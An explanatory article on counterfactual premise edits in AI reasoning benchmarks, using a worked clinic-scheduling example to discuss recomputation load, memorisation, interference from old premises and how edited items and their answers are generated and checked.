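# Counterfactual variants in reasoning benchmarks: testing whether models recompute conclusions after a premise is edited

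## What is a counterfactual variant of a test item?

A counterfactual variant is a question from a reasoning benchmark with one fact changed. Researchers use these benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well AI systems draw conclusions from stated facts. Most of the systems they test are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. The training text may include the benchmark questions or near copies, so a model can answer correctly by working the problem out or by repeating a familiar solution. To help tell these apart, the benchmark builder works out the answer that follows from the changed fact and checks whether the model reaches it.

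### A morning at the clinic

Take a small item:

> A clinic opens at 9:00 and the doctor starts at once. Each appointment lasts 20 minutes. She sees 6 patients, takes a 30-minute break, then sees 3 more. A bus leaves from the door at 12:40. When does she finish, and does she catch the bus?

Six appointments take two hours, so the break runs from 11:00 to 11:30. Three more take an hour. She finishes at 12:30 and catches the bus with ten minutes to spare.

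The same item in other words:

> A doctor's first patient comes in at 9:00, just as the clinic opens. She spends 20 minutes with each patient. After 6 patients she rests for 30 minutes, then sees the remaining 3. A bus leaves from outside at 12:40. What time does she finish, and is she in time for the bus?

The facts and the answer are unchanged. If we instead change one number in the original wording, so that each appointment lasts 25 minutes, she finishes at 13:15, 35 minutes after the bus left.

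| Version | Change | Break | Finishes | Catches the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 11:00–11:30 | 12:30 | yes |
| Paraphrase | wording only | 11:00–11:30 | 12:30 | yes |
| Edited | 20 minutes becomes 25 | 11:30–12:00 | 13:15 | no |

One wrong answer to watch for on the edited item is 12:30, the *stale answer*, which was correct for the original. A model that gives it may have recalled the old solution or overlooked the new number, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Another is 13:00, which a model reaches if it applies the edit only partway, using the new length for the six patients before the break and the old length for the three after it. (The opposite mistake gives 12:45.) Scoring only the bus question would not distinguish 13:00 from the correct 13:15, because the doctor misses the bus either way.

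A *premise* is any fact or rule that an item states, such as the opening time, the length of an appointment or the departure of the bus. A *conclusion* is anything that follows from the premises, so "the break ends at 11:30" and "she catches the bus" are both conclusions. The *correct answer*, which machine-learning papers usually call the gold answer or gold label, is the conclusion that answers the question, derived from that version's premises. A *paraphrase control* is an item with new wording but the same facts and answer. A *premise edit* is a change to one stated fact or rule, and a *counterfactual variant* is the edited item with its newly derived answer. The original, its paraphrases and its edited versions make up an *item family*.

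*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026), a method for turning logic questions into tests of this kind, represents each test case as a tuple $(P, q, y_0, P', y_1, t)$ of original premises, question, original answer, edited premises, new answer and type of edit. The new answer $y_1$ can be the same as $y_0$. If the bus is moved to 12:35, the doctor still finishes at 12:30 and still catches it. That edit is *answer-preserving*, while the change to 25 minutes is *answer-changing*. Benchmark builders need both kinds, because otherwise a model could do well by changing its answer after every edit.

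Item families like this are also used outside testing, to train models. Li, He and Du (2026), in *CROP*, started from 17,398 mathematics prompts and obtained 16,594 usable triplets, each with an original, a paraphrase and a version in which one material condition differs. They used the triplets to train small models. For each position in a response, they measured how far a teacher model's predictions shifted under the changed condition and subtracted the shift under the paraphrase. The paraphrase is needed because new wording alone changes a model's output somewhat, and only the change beyond that can plausibly be attributed to the altered condition.

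Researchers use the word "counterfactual" in several senses. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, use it in much the same sense as here, for an input that differs from the original in a meaningful and controlled way, though for their question-answering data they also require a different answer. Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2021), in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, apply it to a text that a given classifier treats differently from the original. By that definition, the 25-minute item would be counterfactual only for a model that changes its answer from 12:30. That doesn't suit a benchmark, whose builder must fix the correct answer before any model sees the item. Judea Pearl's theory of causation uses the word in a stricter sense, which involves first inferring hidden facts from what actually happened.

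### Ancestors from 2020

Benchmark builders adopted this kind of editing around 2020. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the designs are still used. These designs differ in what the editor holds fixed.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For part of the data, workers received a new target label and rewrote the premise to fit it, leaving the hypothesis unchanged and avoiding needless edits. This method is the direct precursor of the premise edit, but the workers started with the answer and looked for a fact to produce it, whereas the clinic edit starts with the fact.

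Keeping the hypothesis fixed reveals whether a classifier ignores the premise. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier could label about 69% of such pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. A classifier that relies only on the hypothesis gives the same label before and after the premise is revised, so it must get at least one of the two wrong. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 Google language model, only on original pairs, its accuracy was more than 30 points lower on the revised premises.

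Experts create *contrast sets* by making small edits that usually change the correct answer to a test item. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets, relying on researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its own authors. In one item about the order of events, an astronaut's career progressed normally "once she was picked"; the editor replaced "once" with "before", which reversed the order. The rest of the text stays the same, including any stylistic quirk a model might have learned to exploit. Scores fell on all ten datasets, most steeply on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic over paragraphs, where MTMSN, a strong model at the time, went from 79.9 to 54.2.

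Models might score lower on edited items because those items are harder or more carelessly written. To check this, Gardner and colleagues took the tests themselves, with different people writing and answering the items. On film reviews, they scored 94.3 on the originals and 93.9 on the edited items. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can track who a phrase refers to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4. That 6.8-point drop is much smaller than the model's 15-point drop, but it is still a reason to test people routinely on edited items.

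*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, which borrows from software engineering, where a tester often knows how two outputs should relate without knowing what either should be. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not raise its sentiment score. The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment system failed 20.8% of the city swaps and 34.6% of the tests with an added negative phrase.

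A paraphrase control is an invariance test. A premise edit corresponds less closely to a directional test. Longer appointments mean a later finish, so a directional test on the clinic item would accept any time after 12:30, including the half-updated answer of 13:00. Catching that error requires checking the response against a newly derived answer.

### Setting difficulty in advance

Researchers created these designs to find out what a model had really learned, not to make items harder by a chosen amount. Gardner and colleagues advise against adding new challenges to a contrast set. Their own edits to DROP sometimes added reasoning steps, however, so the distinction is not sharp. Using edits to raise difficulty on purpose goes beyond these designs and depends on the idea of a difficulty control.

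A *difficulty control* is a property of an item that the builder sets while writing it, before any model has answered, expecting it to make the item easier or harder. In the clinic item, the builder can choose how many patients come after the break, or which premise to edit and therefore how many later conclusions the edit affects. A quicker alternative is to run some models first and label the items they get wrong as hard, but the label then describes those models as much as the items. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process for this reason, since items chosen because one system fails them reflect that system's peculiarities. Some of the failures will also be due to chance, so a set of "hard" items chosen this way will look easier on a second run even if nothing has changed.

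Benchmark builders who categorize their edits beforehand can also find that they misjudged which kinds are harder for a model. Gardner and colleagues recorded the purpose of each DROP edit. The model scored 67.5 on items with added reasoning steps and only 47.3 on items in which the order of events had changed, though most people would probably have expected the added steps to lower its score more.

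Psychological test designers distinguish *radicals*, structural features that affect an item's difficulty, from *incidentals*, surface features that do not. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* gives the example of a memory test with lists of numbers, where the count of digits per number is the radical and the particular numbers are incidentals. A paraphrase control should change only incidentals. The term "item family" also comes from psychological test design, where its meaning is narrower. In *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation*, a family contains items that share their radicals and vary in their incidentals, whereas here it also includes the edited versions.

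For someone who has never seen the original, changing 20 minutes to 25 is hardly a radical, meaning a change that affects an item's difficulty. The steps are the same and the arithmetic is barely harder. If a model still does worse on the edited item, part of the difficulty may come from the original version's solution interfering with the new one, which you couldn't detect by inspecting the edited text alone. A builder can therefore choose the edit in advance, but must measure whether it controls difficulty.

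### Three ways of presenting the change

The same premise edit can reach a model in different forms, and published results often concern only one of them.

With *silent replacement*, the builder writes 25 where the text had 20, and the model sees no trace of the old value. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) contains a clear example. Its items are chains of statements of the form "Every u is a v", followed by a question about which of two categories something belongs to. The edit changes one statement and leaves the question verbatim, but the answer switches to the other category, which a graph search confirms. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) also use silent replacement in *Beyond Surface Forms*, on ordering puzzles and logic problems. They change "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" to "to the left", and a solver program determines whether the answer stays the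 same. Nothing in a silently edited clinic item implies 12:30, so a model that gives that answer has misread the item, miscalculated or recalled the answer from training.

An *appended supposition* keeps the original text and adds a change after it, such as "Suppose each appointment lasted 25 minutes instead." The model has to override the old value, which is still in the text. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) use both formats in *RE-IMAGINE* and treat them as different levels of reasoning. In one of their examples, Janet reads 80 pages a day and Belinda reads 30, and the model is then told to assume that Belinda reads 50. Over six days, Janet now reads 180 more pages than Belinda, compared with 300 under the original facts.

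Xu and colleagues made the same kinds of edit to short computer programs, either by changing the code itself or by describing the change below the original code. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of format. Accuracy fell in both cases for the 2023 and 2024 models they tested, and the described changes were harder. A drop in accuracy on items with appended suppositions therefore reflects both the difficulty of recomputing the conclusion and the difficulty of working out which of two conflicting statements applies.

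In a *revision request*, the model answers the original item, is then shown the change, and answers again. Dhanda's episodes have four turns: an answer, an optional remark on which premise matters most, the revised premises, and a second answer with a verdict on whether the first should change. Because the model's first answer of 12:30 is part of the conversation, a stale second answer may only mean that the model is sticking to what it already wrote.

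Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, withdraw a premise without replacing it. Their rule is to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. Candidate B has priority and the top score (9, against 7 and 5). When the user withdraws the statement about priority, B is still the right choice on score, so the edit is answer-preserving. If another candidate had the top score, the edit would be answer-changing. Withdrawal suits items that have a fallback like this one or accept "uncertain" as an answer. The clinic item has no such fallback, because its finishing time can't be calculated without the length of an appointment.

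In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) test models such as GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on conversations built backwards from existing benchmark questions. They keep the original question as the end point and invent a different value for the user to state earlier and then correct, as when someone asks for a restaurant in New York and then says Brooklyn. The clinic conversation would start with 25 minutes and end with 20. The builder doesn't have to derive a new answer, because the final answer is the published one. This also changes what the test can detect, because a model that has memorised the benchmark already has the right answer, and the stale answer is the one for the invented value.

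## Which conclusions must be worked out again, and why can that be harder than new wording?

In the clinic item, changing 20 minutes to 25 alters four values in the solution, while moving the bus alters at most one, even though each edit replaces only one number in the text. To count these effects, a benchmark builder can draw the item as a *dependency graph*, with a node for every premise and derived value, and an arrow from each node to whatever the solver computes from it.

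### The clinic item as a graph

If $L$ stands for the length of an appointment, the solution has four derived values:

| Derived value | How to compute it | Original value |
|---|---|---|
| Start of break | 9:00 + 6 × $L$ | 11:00 |
| End of break | start of break + 30 minutes | 11:30 |
| Finishing time | end of break + 3 × $L$ | 12:30 |
| Bus caught? | is the finishing time before 12:40? | yes |

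The arrows between the derived values form a single chain from the start of the break to the bus. $L$ has arrows to both the start of the break and the finishing time, so a solver has to use the new number twice. If it misses either place, its answer is only partly updated. The end of the break changes only because the start does.

A *dependent conclusion* of a premise is any node that you can reach by following arrows from it. All four derived values depend on the length of an appointment, and only the last depends on the bus timetable. The *recomputation load* of an edit is the number of nodes that both descend from the edited premise and feed the question, counting the question itself. For an edited premise $p$ and a question $q$,

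$$k(p,q) = |D(p) \cap (A(q) \cup \{q\})|,$$

where $D(p)$ is the set of nodes downstream of $p$ and $A(q)$ the set of nodes upstream of $q$. If the question were only when the break starts, a new appointment length would have a load of 1 and a new bus time a load of 0.

Here are four edits, with the question of whether the doctor catches the bus:

| Edit | Break | Finishes | Catches the bus | Load | Answer |
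|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments last 25 minutes | 11:30–12:00 | 13:15 | no | 4 | changes |
| Appointments last 18 minutes | 10:48–11:18 | 12:12 | yes | 4 | stays |
| Bus leaves at 12:20 | 11:00–11:30 | 12:30 | no | 1 | changes |
| Bus leaves at 12:50 | 11:00–11:30 | 12:30 | yes | 1 | stays |

An edit can have high or low load whether or not it changes the answer. If a benchmark builder compared only the 25-minute edit with the 12:50 bus edit, both load and answer change would vary, and the builder couldn't tell which had lowered a model's score. Load includes values that must be rechecked even though they stay the same. With 18-minute appointments, the solver still has to check the bus again before answering "yes".

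Two more edits supply the intermediate loads. Adding a fourth patient after the break has a load of 2 (she finishes at 12:50), and making the break 45 minutes long has a load of 3 (she finishes at 12:45). Together with the 12:20 bus and the 25-minute appointments, these edits cover loads 1 to 4, and each changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

These counts depend on how finely the builder divides the solution. Someone could add up all nine appointments and the break together, find that the doctor finishes 210 minutes after 9:00, and never work out when the break starts. On that graph the 25-minute edit has a load of 2. Xu and colleagues divide solutions mechanically by turning each mathematics question into a short Python program and drawing a node for each variable. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles the same problem by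 defining the number of steps relative to a chosen decomposition. Loads can therefore be compared within one graph, but across items only if the builder has divided them all by the same rule.

### Keeping track of dependents

AI researchers wrote programs to track these dependencies in the 1970s. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, describes a module that records a justification for each belief a program holds, listing the other beliefs that support it. When a belief changes, the module uses these records to find every belief that depends on it and determine again whether each one is still supported. A fuller account appeared as a journal article in 1979, and the name *truth maintenance system* is still in use.

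In the clinic item, the justification for the finishing time would list the end of the break, the length of an appointment and the three remaining patients. Such a program re-evaluates only one node after an edit to the bus time, but four after an edit to the appointment length. In the survey *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) explains that the program can reuse most of its work from one query to the next if two consecutive queries rest on large sets of premises that differ in only a few places. For a solver of this kind, recomputation load is the amount of work an edit requires.

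Removing a premise takes more care than adding one. In ordinary deduction, a new premise can't undo a conclusion because the old derivation still works, so the solver only has to look for further conclusions. Removing a premise puts everything derived from it in doubt, but some of those conclusions may have a second derivation. Suppose the clinic item also stated that the receptionist locks up at 12:35, once the doctor has finished. The solver could then show in two ways that she catches the 12:40 bus. If the builder deletes the length of an appointment, the solver can't calculate the break or the exact finishing time, but can still conclude that she catches the bus. If the builder instead deletes the sentence about the receptionist, the original arithmetic gives the same answer. "Cannot tell" is correct only if both are deleted, but a solver that discarded every conclusion derived from a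 deleted premise would give that answer after either deletion alone.

The lecture summary *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* describes how a program avoids this mistake. The program lists the changed node and all its repercussions and suspends their status. For each one, it then looks for another valid justification, marks the node OUT if it finds none, and passes any change on to the next nodes. The justification must be well founded, meaning not circular. Otherwise "she caught the bus, so she must have finished in time" and "she finished in time, so she caught the bus" could keep supporting each other after every other reason had been removed.

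Database designers have the same problem with stored query results. In *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993) count the derivations of each derived row, so that a row can stay after a deletion if it still has another derivation. Where rows can derive from one another recursively, they use a cruder method that deletes too many rows and then rederives those that still follow. This method is outlined in a set of reading notes on their paper, also titled *Maintaining views incrementally* (2015).

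Replacing one value in a premise with another removes one fact and adds a different one. If the item includes the receptionist, changing 20 minutes to 25 produces a contradiction, because the doctor would finish at 13:15 in a building locked at 12:35. Redundant facts that still support a conclusion after a premise is deleted can therefore contradict a replacement premise.

Adding a fact can overturn a conclusion if a rule has a built-in exception. Doyle's system lets the *absence* of a belief serve as a justification, and Park, Lim and Choi use a selection rule of this type in their retraction tests. The highest scorer wins if nobody has priority, so adding the fact that someone else has priority cancels the earlier choice.

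Recent benchmarks include conclusions that still hold after a premise is removed. In one task of *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought* (2026), the edit removes the direct link from "Governance" to "Adaptation" in a diagram, but governance still affects adaptation indirectly, by setting rules for actors who take part in it. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that, in AI agents with long-term memory, a change may affect only some of the states reachable from it, and fewer when some of those states have independent support. To decide whether an arrow belongs in the dependency graph, their system checks whether the dependent state would still hold if its premise failed and all other evidence stayed the same. A benchmark builder can run the same check on each arrow in an item.

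Their example is a user who is free on Friday afternoon, so a 3 p.m. review is feasible and the agent plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts only the first of these states, and a memory system that corrects just that one will still book the meeting. In tests on 50 cases, the researchers' system was better than a reimplemented rival at identifying the affected states, by 6.9 points when the consequence was one step away and by 26.0 when it was three or more steps away. The widening gap fits the idea that systems mainly miss distant consequences, though 50 cases is a small sample and the system's own designers wrote them.

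Explicit repair doesn't always improve answers, however. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a test that used extra model calls to revise every conclusion whose supporting claim had changed. Answer scores fell in five of six comparisons. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, the score fell from 72.6 to 68.5. The final answer drew on the source text anyway, so the repairs may have added little while creating many chances for mistakes. Starting again from the text takes more steps, but it leaves the solver with no old results to sort through.

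### The solver that starts afresh

This raises a difficulty for using edits to make items harder. With silent replacement, a model gets only the 25-minute version. It works out the start of the break, the end of the break, the finishing time and whether the doctor catches the bus. It would take the same four steps for the original or a paraphrase. Even the 12:20 bus version, where the load is 1, takes four steps, because the model has no earlier finishing time to reuse. Load measures the difference between two items, so it need not match the number of steps a model takes when it gets only one of them.

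If such a solver gets each step right with probability $p$, its accuracy is $p^4$ on every version and the paired drop is zero. A solver with perfect bookkeeping should also do no worse on edited items, since it starts with correct results and has to replace at most four. Edited items should therefore be harder only if something from the original interferes, or if the edit changes something about the problem other than load.

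There are five plausible sources, and each predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Source of difficulty | Error to expect | Edits it should affect | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | the original answer | answer-changing edits of any load | a newly written item family |
| Remembered method | the old procedure applied to the new facts | changed rules more than changed numbers | a problem of an unfamiliar type |
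| World knowledge | the answer under ordinary facts | implausible premises | a plausible edit with the same load |
| Old and new premises both in view | an old value somewhere in the working | appended suppositions and revision requests | silent replacement |
| Harder numbers or more steps | miscellaneous slips | any edit that adds work | easier numbers, the same number of steps |

A model with a *remembered answer* would say "yes" to all four versions of the bus question in the earlier table. It would be right about the 18-minute appointments and the 12:50 bus without working out either answer, and wrong about the other two. Load would not affect its answers. A test with only answer-preserving edits would give this model a perfect score.

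A *remembered method* is more useful to a model than a remembered answer, because it works with new numbers. The method for the clinic item handles all four edits correctly. It fails when the builder changes a rule, for instance by making appointments after the break half as long. That edit has a load of only 2, so here a low-load edit could be harder than a high-load one. The doctor would finish at 12:00, but the old method gives 12:30, which is also the remembered answer. To tell whether a model used the old method or remembered the answer, the builder can make the same change in the 18-minute version. The correct time is then 11:45 and the old method gives 12:12, so 12:30 can only be the remembered answer or a coincidence.

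Xu and colleagues attribute part of the drops they found to memorisation, because models from 2023 and 2024 scored around ten points lower on school mathematics when only the numbers changed. But we can't tell from such a drop whether a model had memorised the answer or a worked solution with some of the old numbers still in it.

*World knowledge* can interfere even if a model has never seen the item. A 25-minute appointment is as ordinary as a 20-minute one, so world knowledge shouldn't interfere with any of the four edits. If the clinic's clocks counted 50 minutes to the hour, however, the break would start at 11:20 and end at 12:00, and the doctor would finish at 13:10. The load is 4, as with the 25-minute appointments, so a larger drop in accuracy on this version would suggest that the strange premise was the cause. A model that reverts to 60-minute hours answers 12:30, which is also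 the stale answer, so on an item from a published benchmark the model could have remembered it.

### When the old premise is still on the page

When an edit is appended as a supposition or a revision request, the old value stays in the prompt, so a model can give a stale answer even if it hasn't memorized the original problem. Several groups have studied this with lists of updates in which the model has to report the latest value. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes the problem with a term from psychology, *proactive interference*, which means that earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. Wrong answers were mostly the values just before the current one when there were few updates, but came from further back as the number of updates grew. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared 39 models and found that in every one, earlier values interfered with later ones more than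 later values interfered with earlier ones. Studies of people learning pairs of words typically find the opposite.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether old values cause errors themselves or only by making the text longer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, was nearly perfect on long texts without overwriting, but got worse as old values accumulated in texts of the same length. In 331 of its 333 failures, it answered with an old value of the right variable. Its internal activations usually still contained the current value. On dialogues where the model answered with an old value, a simple classifier trained on these activations gave the current value an average probability of about 85%.

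To explain this, Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer model in which the probability of copying a value equals the attention paid to it. If all values receive equal attention, the model copies the current value with probability one half when there is one old value, and one quarter when there are three. Real models distinguish current values from old ones much better than that, but the arithmetic shows how several old values can together outweigh the current one when none of them would alone. A premise edit normally leaves only one old value in the text, so this mechanism should be weakest in that case.

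Newer models handle simple overwriting, but they can still fail to work out the current state from a complicated history. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues gave two 2026 models complete logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses ran out of space. When given a snapshot of the current state instead of the log, both models answered all 40 correctly.

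The snapshots put the models in nearly the same position as a fresh solver, so this is strong evidence that working out the current state can be hard even when the question about it is easy. It is weaker evidence about the effect of old values themselves, because the snapshots also spared the models from tracing 2,048 operations.

### Edits that change the amount of work

An edit can also make the problem itself harder. Multiplying 6 by 18 takes a little more care than multiplying 6 by 20, even for a solver that has never seen the original. The effect can be much larger in planning problems. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) describes a delivery driver who starts at a coffee shop while the truck is at the depot. The driver can't walk between them, so no plan exists. If the driver starts at the depot instead, the answer changes from "impossible"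 to a plan with six actions: load the meat, load the coffee, drive to the butcher, unload, drive to the coffee shop, unload.

Benchmark builders can check whether extra steps explain lower scores on edited items by comparing items whose solutions are the same length. Xu and colleagues did this with the 2023 and 2024 models they tested, counting the arithmetic operations in each solution. The models still scored lower on edited items than on originals with the same number of operations. They even did worse on three-operation items with an appended change than on seven-operation originals. Extra steps can't explain that gap, though the count doesn't measure how awkward the numbers are or how hard the appended sentence is to interpret.

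### A simple model of missed updates

Suppose that a model starts out with the old values, either from memory or from the page, and replaces each dependent value with probability $u$. If a single missed update spoils the result, its accuracy on an edit with load $k$ is

$$\text{accuracy} = u^k.$$

With $u = 0.95$, the predicted accuracy is 0.95 for a new bus time and $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ for a new appointment length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for long tasks and derives $\ln s / \ln u$ as the length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$. For $s = 0.5$ and $u = 0.95$, this length is 13.5, so accuracy would drop below 50% at a load of 14.

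The model can also make ordinary errors. If it carries out each of the four steps correctly with probability $p$, its accuracy is $p^4$ on the original and $p^4 u^k$ on the edited item, so the ratio of edited to original accuracy is $u^k$. With $p = 0.99$, accuracy is 0.96 on the original and 0.78 on the 25-minute edit. A solver that starts afresh has no old values to keep, so its $u$ is 1.

The formula assumes that every missed update lowers the score, which isn't true of the bus question. If a model fails to move the break but uses the new length afterwards, the doctor finishes at 12:45 and still misses the bus. The model needs only the last two updates to answer "no", so its accuracy is $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ if we ignore ordinary slips. On the 18-minute edit, every mixture of old and new values has her finishing by 12:30, so the model is always right. To see the 0.81, the builder has to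 score all four derived values. Asking for the finishing time tests three of the updates and gives 0.86.

Another assumption is that $u$ stays the same from one update to the next. The updates needn't be independent. Liu and colleagues obtain a product of this kind from the chain rule of probability, and their derivation needs only that each step has the same chance of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Sometimes that is realistic. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested models on a puzzle with increasing numbers of disks and found that the error rate per step hardly changed.

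Elsewhere the chance of an error depends on what came before. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Planting more mistakes lowered accuracy at turn 100, but not for models that reason at length before answering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the formula only as a baseline. Recovery from errors raises the true figure, and dependence between errors can move it either way.

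*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows that the baseline can be far off. Its tasks are chains of up to 20 operations on simulated web services, and 19 models attempted both the single operations and the chains. Multiplying the success rates for single operations predicted 84.3% success on chains of two, close to the observed 84.4%. For chains of 20 it predicted 41.4%, but the models achieved 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which doesn't check every intermediate result in a long chain. The rest is probably because a model that succeeds in the early parts of a task tends to succeed in the later ones.

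Such correlation seems especially likely for premise edits. A model that uses the 25 before the break will probably use it after the break too. In the extreme case, it detects the change with probability 0.95 and then updates every dependent value correctly, so its accuracy is 0.95 whatever the load. The ladder of clinic edits can distinguish this case from independent updates if the builder scores every dependent value. Accuracy should fall from 0.95 for the 12:20 bus to 0.90 for the extra patient, 0.86 for the longer break and 0.81 for the longer appointments if the model updates each value independently, but stay at 0.95 for all four edits if it only has to detect the change.

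## How are edited items written and their new answers verified?

To score every dependent value, a benchmark builder has to know what each one should be after the edit. Working them out by hand takes a minute for the clinic item, but for thousands of items it is slow and some answers will be wrong. Many recent builders therefore turn each item into a program or a set of logical formulas, make the edit there, and have a computer work out the new answer.

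### Into code and back

The clinic item fits into five lines of Python, with times in minutes after midnight:

```
appointment = 20
break_start = 9*60 + 6*appointment
break_end = break_start + 30
finish = break_end + 3*appointment
catches_bus = finish < 12*60 + 40
```

The builder first runs this on the original item. It gives 750 minutes, or 12:30, and a "yes" for the bus, which matches the known answer. Xu and colleagues started with 970 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and Python solutions written by a language model. They dropped every item whose program did not produce the published answer.

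A program can pass this test and still give wrong answers after an edit. Suppose it had 11:30 typed in as the end of the break. It would still give 12:30 for the original question, but with 25-minute appointments it would give 12:45, because the break wouldn't move. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues required the fixed numbers in each program to match the numbers in the question, apart from common knowledge such as 60 minutes to the hour. The faulty program would fail this check because 11:30 doesn't appear in the clinic question.

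Next, the builder changes a premise. With `appointment = 25`, the program gives 13:15 and a missed bus, along with the new times for the break. It helps to check that the premise affects the answer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) describes building word problems around a hidden quantity, then varying that quantity and generating a new problem if the answer doesn't change. A single trial could mislead the builder when the question is yes-or-no, because 18-minute appointments leave the answer at "yes" while 25-minute ones change it to "no".

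The builder then has to write the edit into the question's text. If only a number changes, the builder can replace it, for example "20" with "25". Other edits need a new sentence. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the original question, its program and the change to the code, and had it write the new sentence. GPT-4o then translated the new text back into a program, and they kept the item only if this program gave the expected answer.

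Say the new sentence read "Suppose each appointment after the break lasted 25 minutes instead." The back-translated program would compute a finish time of 12:45 instead of 13:15, so the builder would catch the mistake. Comparing only the answers to the bus question would miss it, so comparing the intermediate values is safer. But this still won't catch a misreading that the model makes both when writing the sentence and when translating it back.

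Thatikonda and colleagues translate their logic puzzles back one sentence at a time. They give a model the original sentence and the edited formula, and ask it to correct the sentence to match the formula, which leaves little room for other wording to change. Three annotators judged 89 of 90 sampled sentences valid. The one error came from the first step, where the formula had misrepresented the original sentence.

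### What a program doesn't notice

A program will compute an answer even from absurd premises. If each appointment lasts 200 minutes, the program above gives the doctor's finishing time as 39:30. Xu and colleagues kept new values to the same type and sign as the old ones. This rules out half a patient or a break of minus 30 minutes, but not a 200-minute appointment.

An edit can also make another premise inconsistent. If the clinic text added that the doctor sees three patients an hour, changing 20 minutes to 25 would make that sentence false, but a program that never used the sentence would run as before. A similar problem appears in GSM-Symbolic, a published set of GSM8K problems with names and numbers that vary from copy to copy. One question is about a man who catches six cod, and it gives the price per kilogram but the weights of only the first, second and last fish. Singh, Tu and colleagues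 (2026) point out in *GSM-SEM* that the other three weights can't be determined. Presumably the template let the number of fish vary but kept the sentence about their weights fixed.

Some edits leave the answer open to interpretation. If the break lasts 40 minutes, the doctor finishes at exactly 12:40. The program outputs that she misses the bus, because it uses `<` rather than `<=`, but a reader could reasonably conclude that she catches it.

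Other edits leave more than one possible answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a method that makes new problems by hiding one of the numbers and asking for it. In the clinic example, the builder could state that the doctor finishes at 12:30 and ask how long each appointment lasts. If the text said only that she catches the bus, any length up to 21 minutes would fit. The method uses a language model to screen for problems that have multiple answers or reveal the hidden number.

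A logic solver can do both checks more rigorously if the builder encodes every stated fact as a constraint. If no solution satisfies all the facts, they contradict one another. If there is a solution, the builder adds a constraint that the answer must differ from the first one and runs the solver again. A second solution means the answer isn't unique. But the solver can check only the encoded facts, so it would miss the sentence about three patients an hour if the builder had left it out as redundant.

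A program also won't flag a valid edit that only makes the arithmetic harder, such as a change to 23-minute appointments, so the builder has to choose new values that are about as easy to work with as the old ones. Li and colleagues tell their model to change exactly one explicit condition and keep a unique, finite answer of the same type. These rules are sensible for any edit, but they don't control how hard the arithmetic is either.

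### How many items are wrong?

Xu and colleagues reviewed a sample of each type of edit by hand, counting an item as valid if the question was clear and the answer correct. The clinic examples here are additions, to show what each type means:

| Edit | Clinic example | Invalid items |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact added | The nurse's break is twice as long as the doctor's. | 0.00% |
| Numbers replaced | Each appointment lasts 25 minutes. | 3.33% |
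| New factor appended | Suppose a new form added 5 minutes to each appointment. | 5.00% |
| Condition appended | Suppose she skips the break if she has already seen more than 5 patients. | 5.00% |
| New value appended | Suppose each appointment lasted 25 minutes instead. | 6.67% |

The reported sample is 50 items per type. Each item would then count for 2 percentage points, which doesn't quite fit the reported percentages, though a sample of 60 would. Either sample is small, so the differences between the types may be due to chance. Four invalid items in 60, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

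These errors matter because a model that solves a faulty item correctly usually gets no credit for it. Let $a_0$ be a model's accuracy on the originals, $a_1$ its accuracy on valid edited items, and $e$ the share of edited items that are invalid. If the model never scores on an invalid item, the measured drop is

$$a_0 - (1-e)\,a_1 = (a_0 - a_1) + e\,a_1.$$

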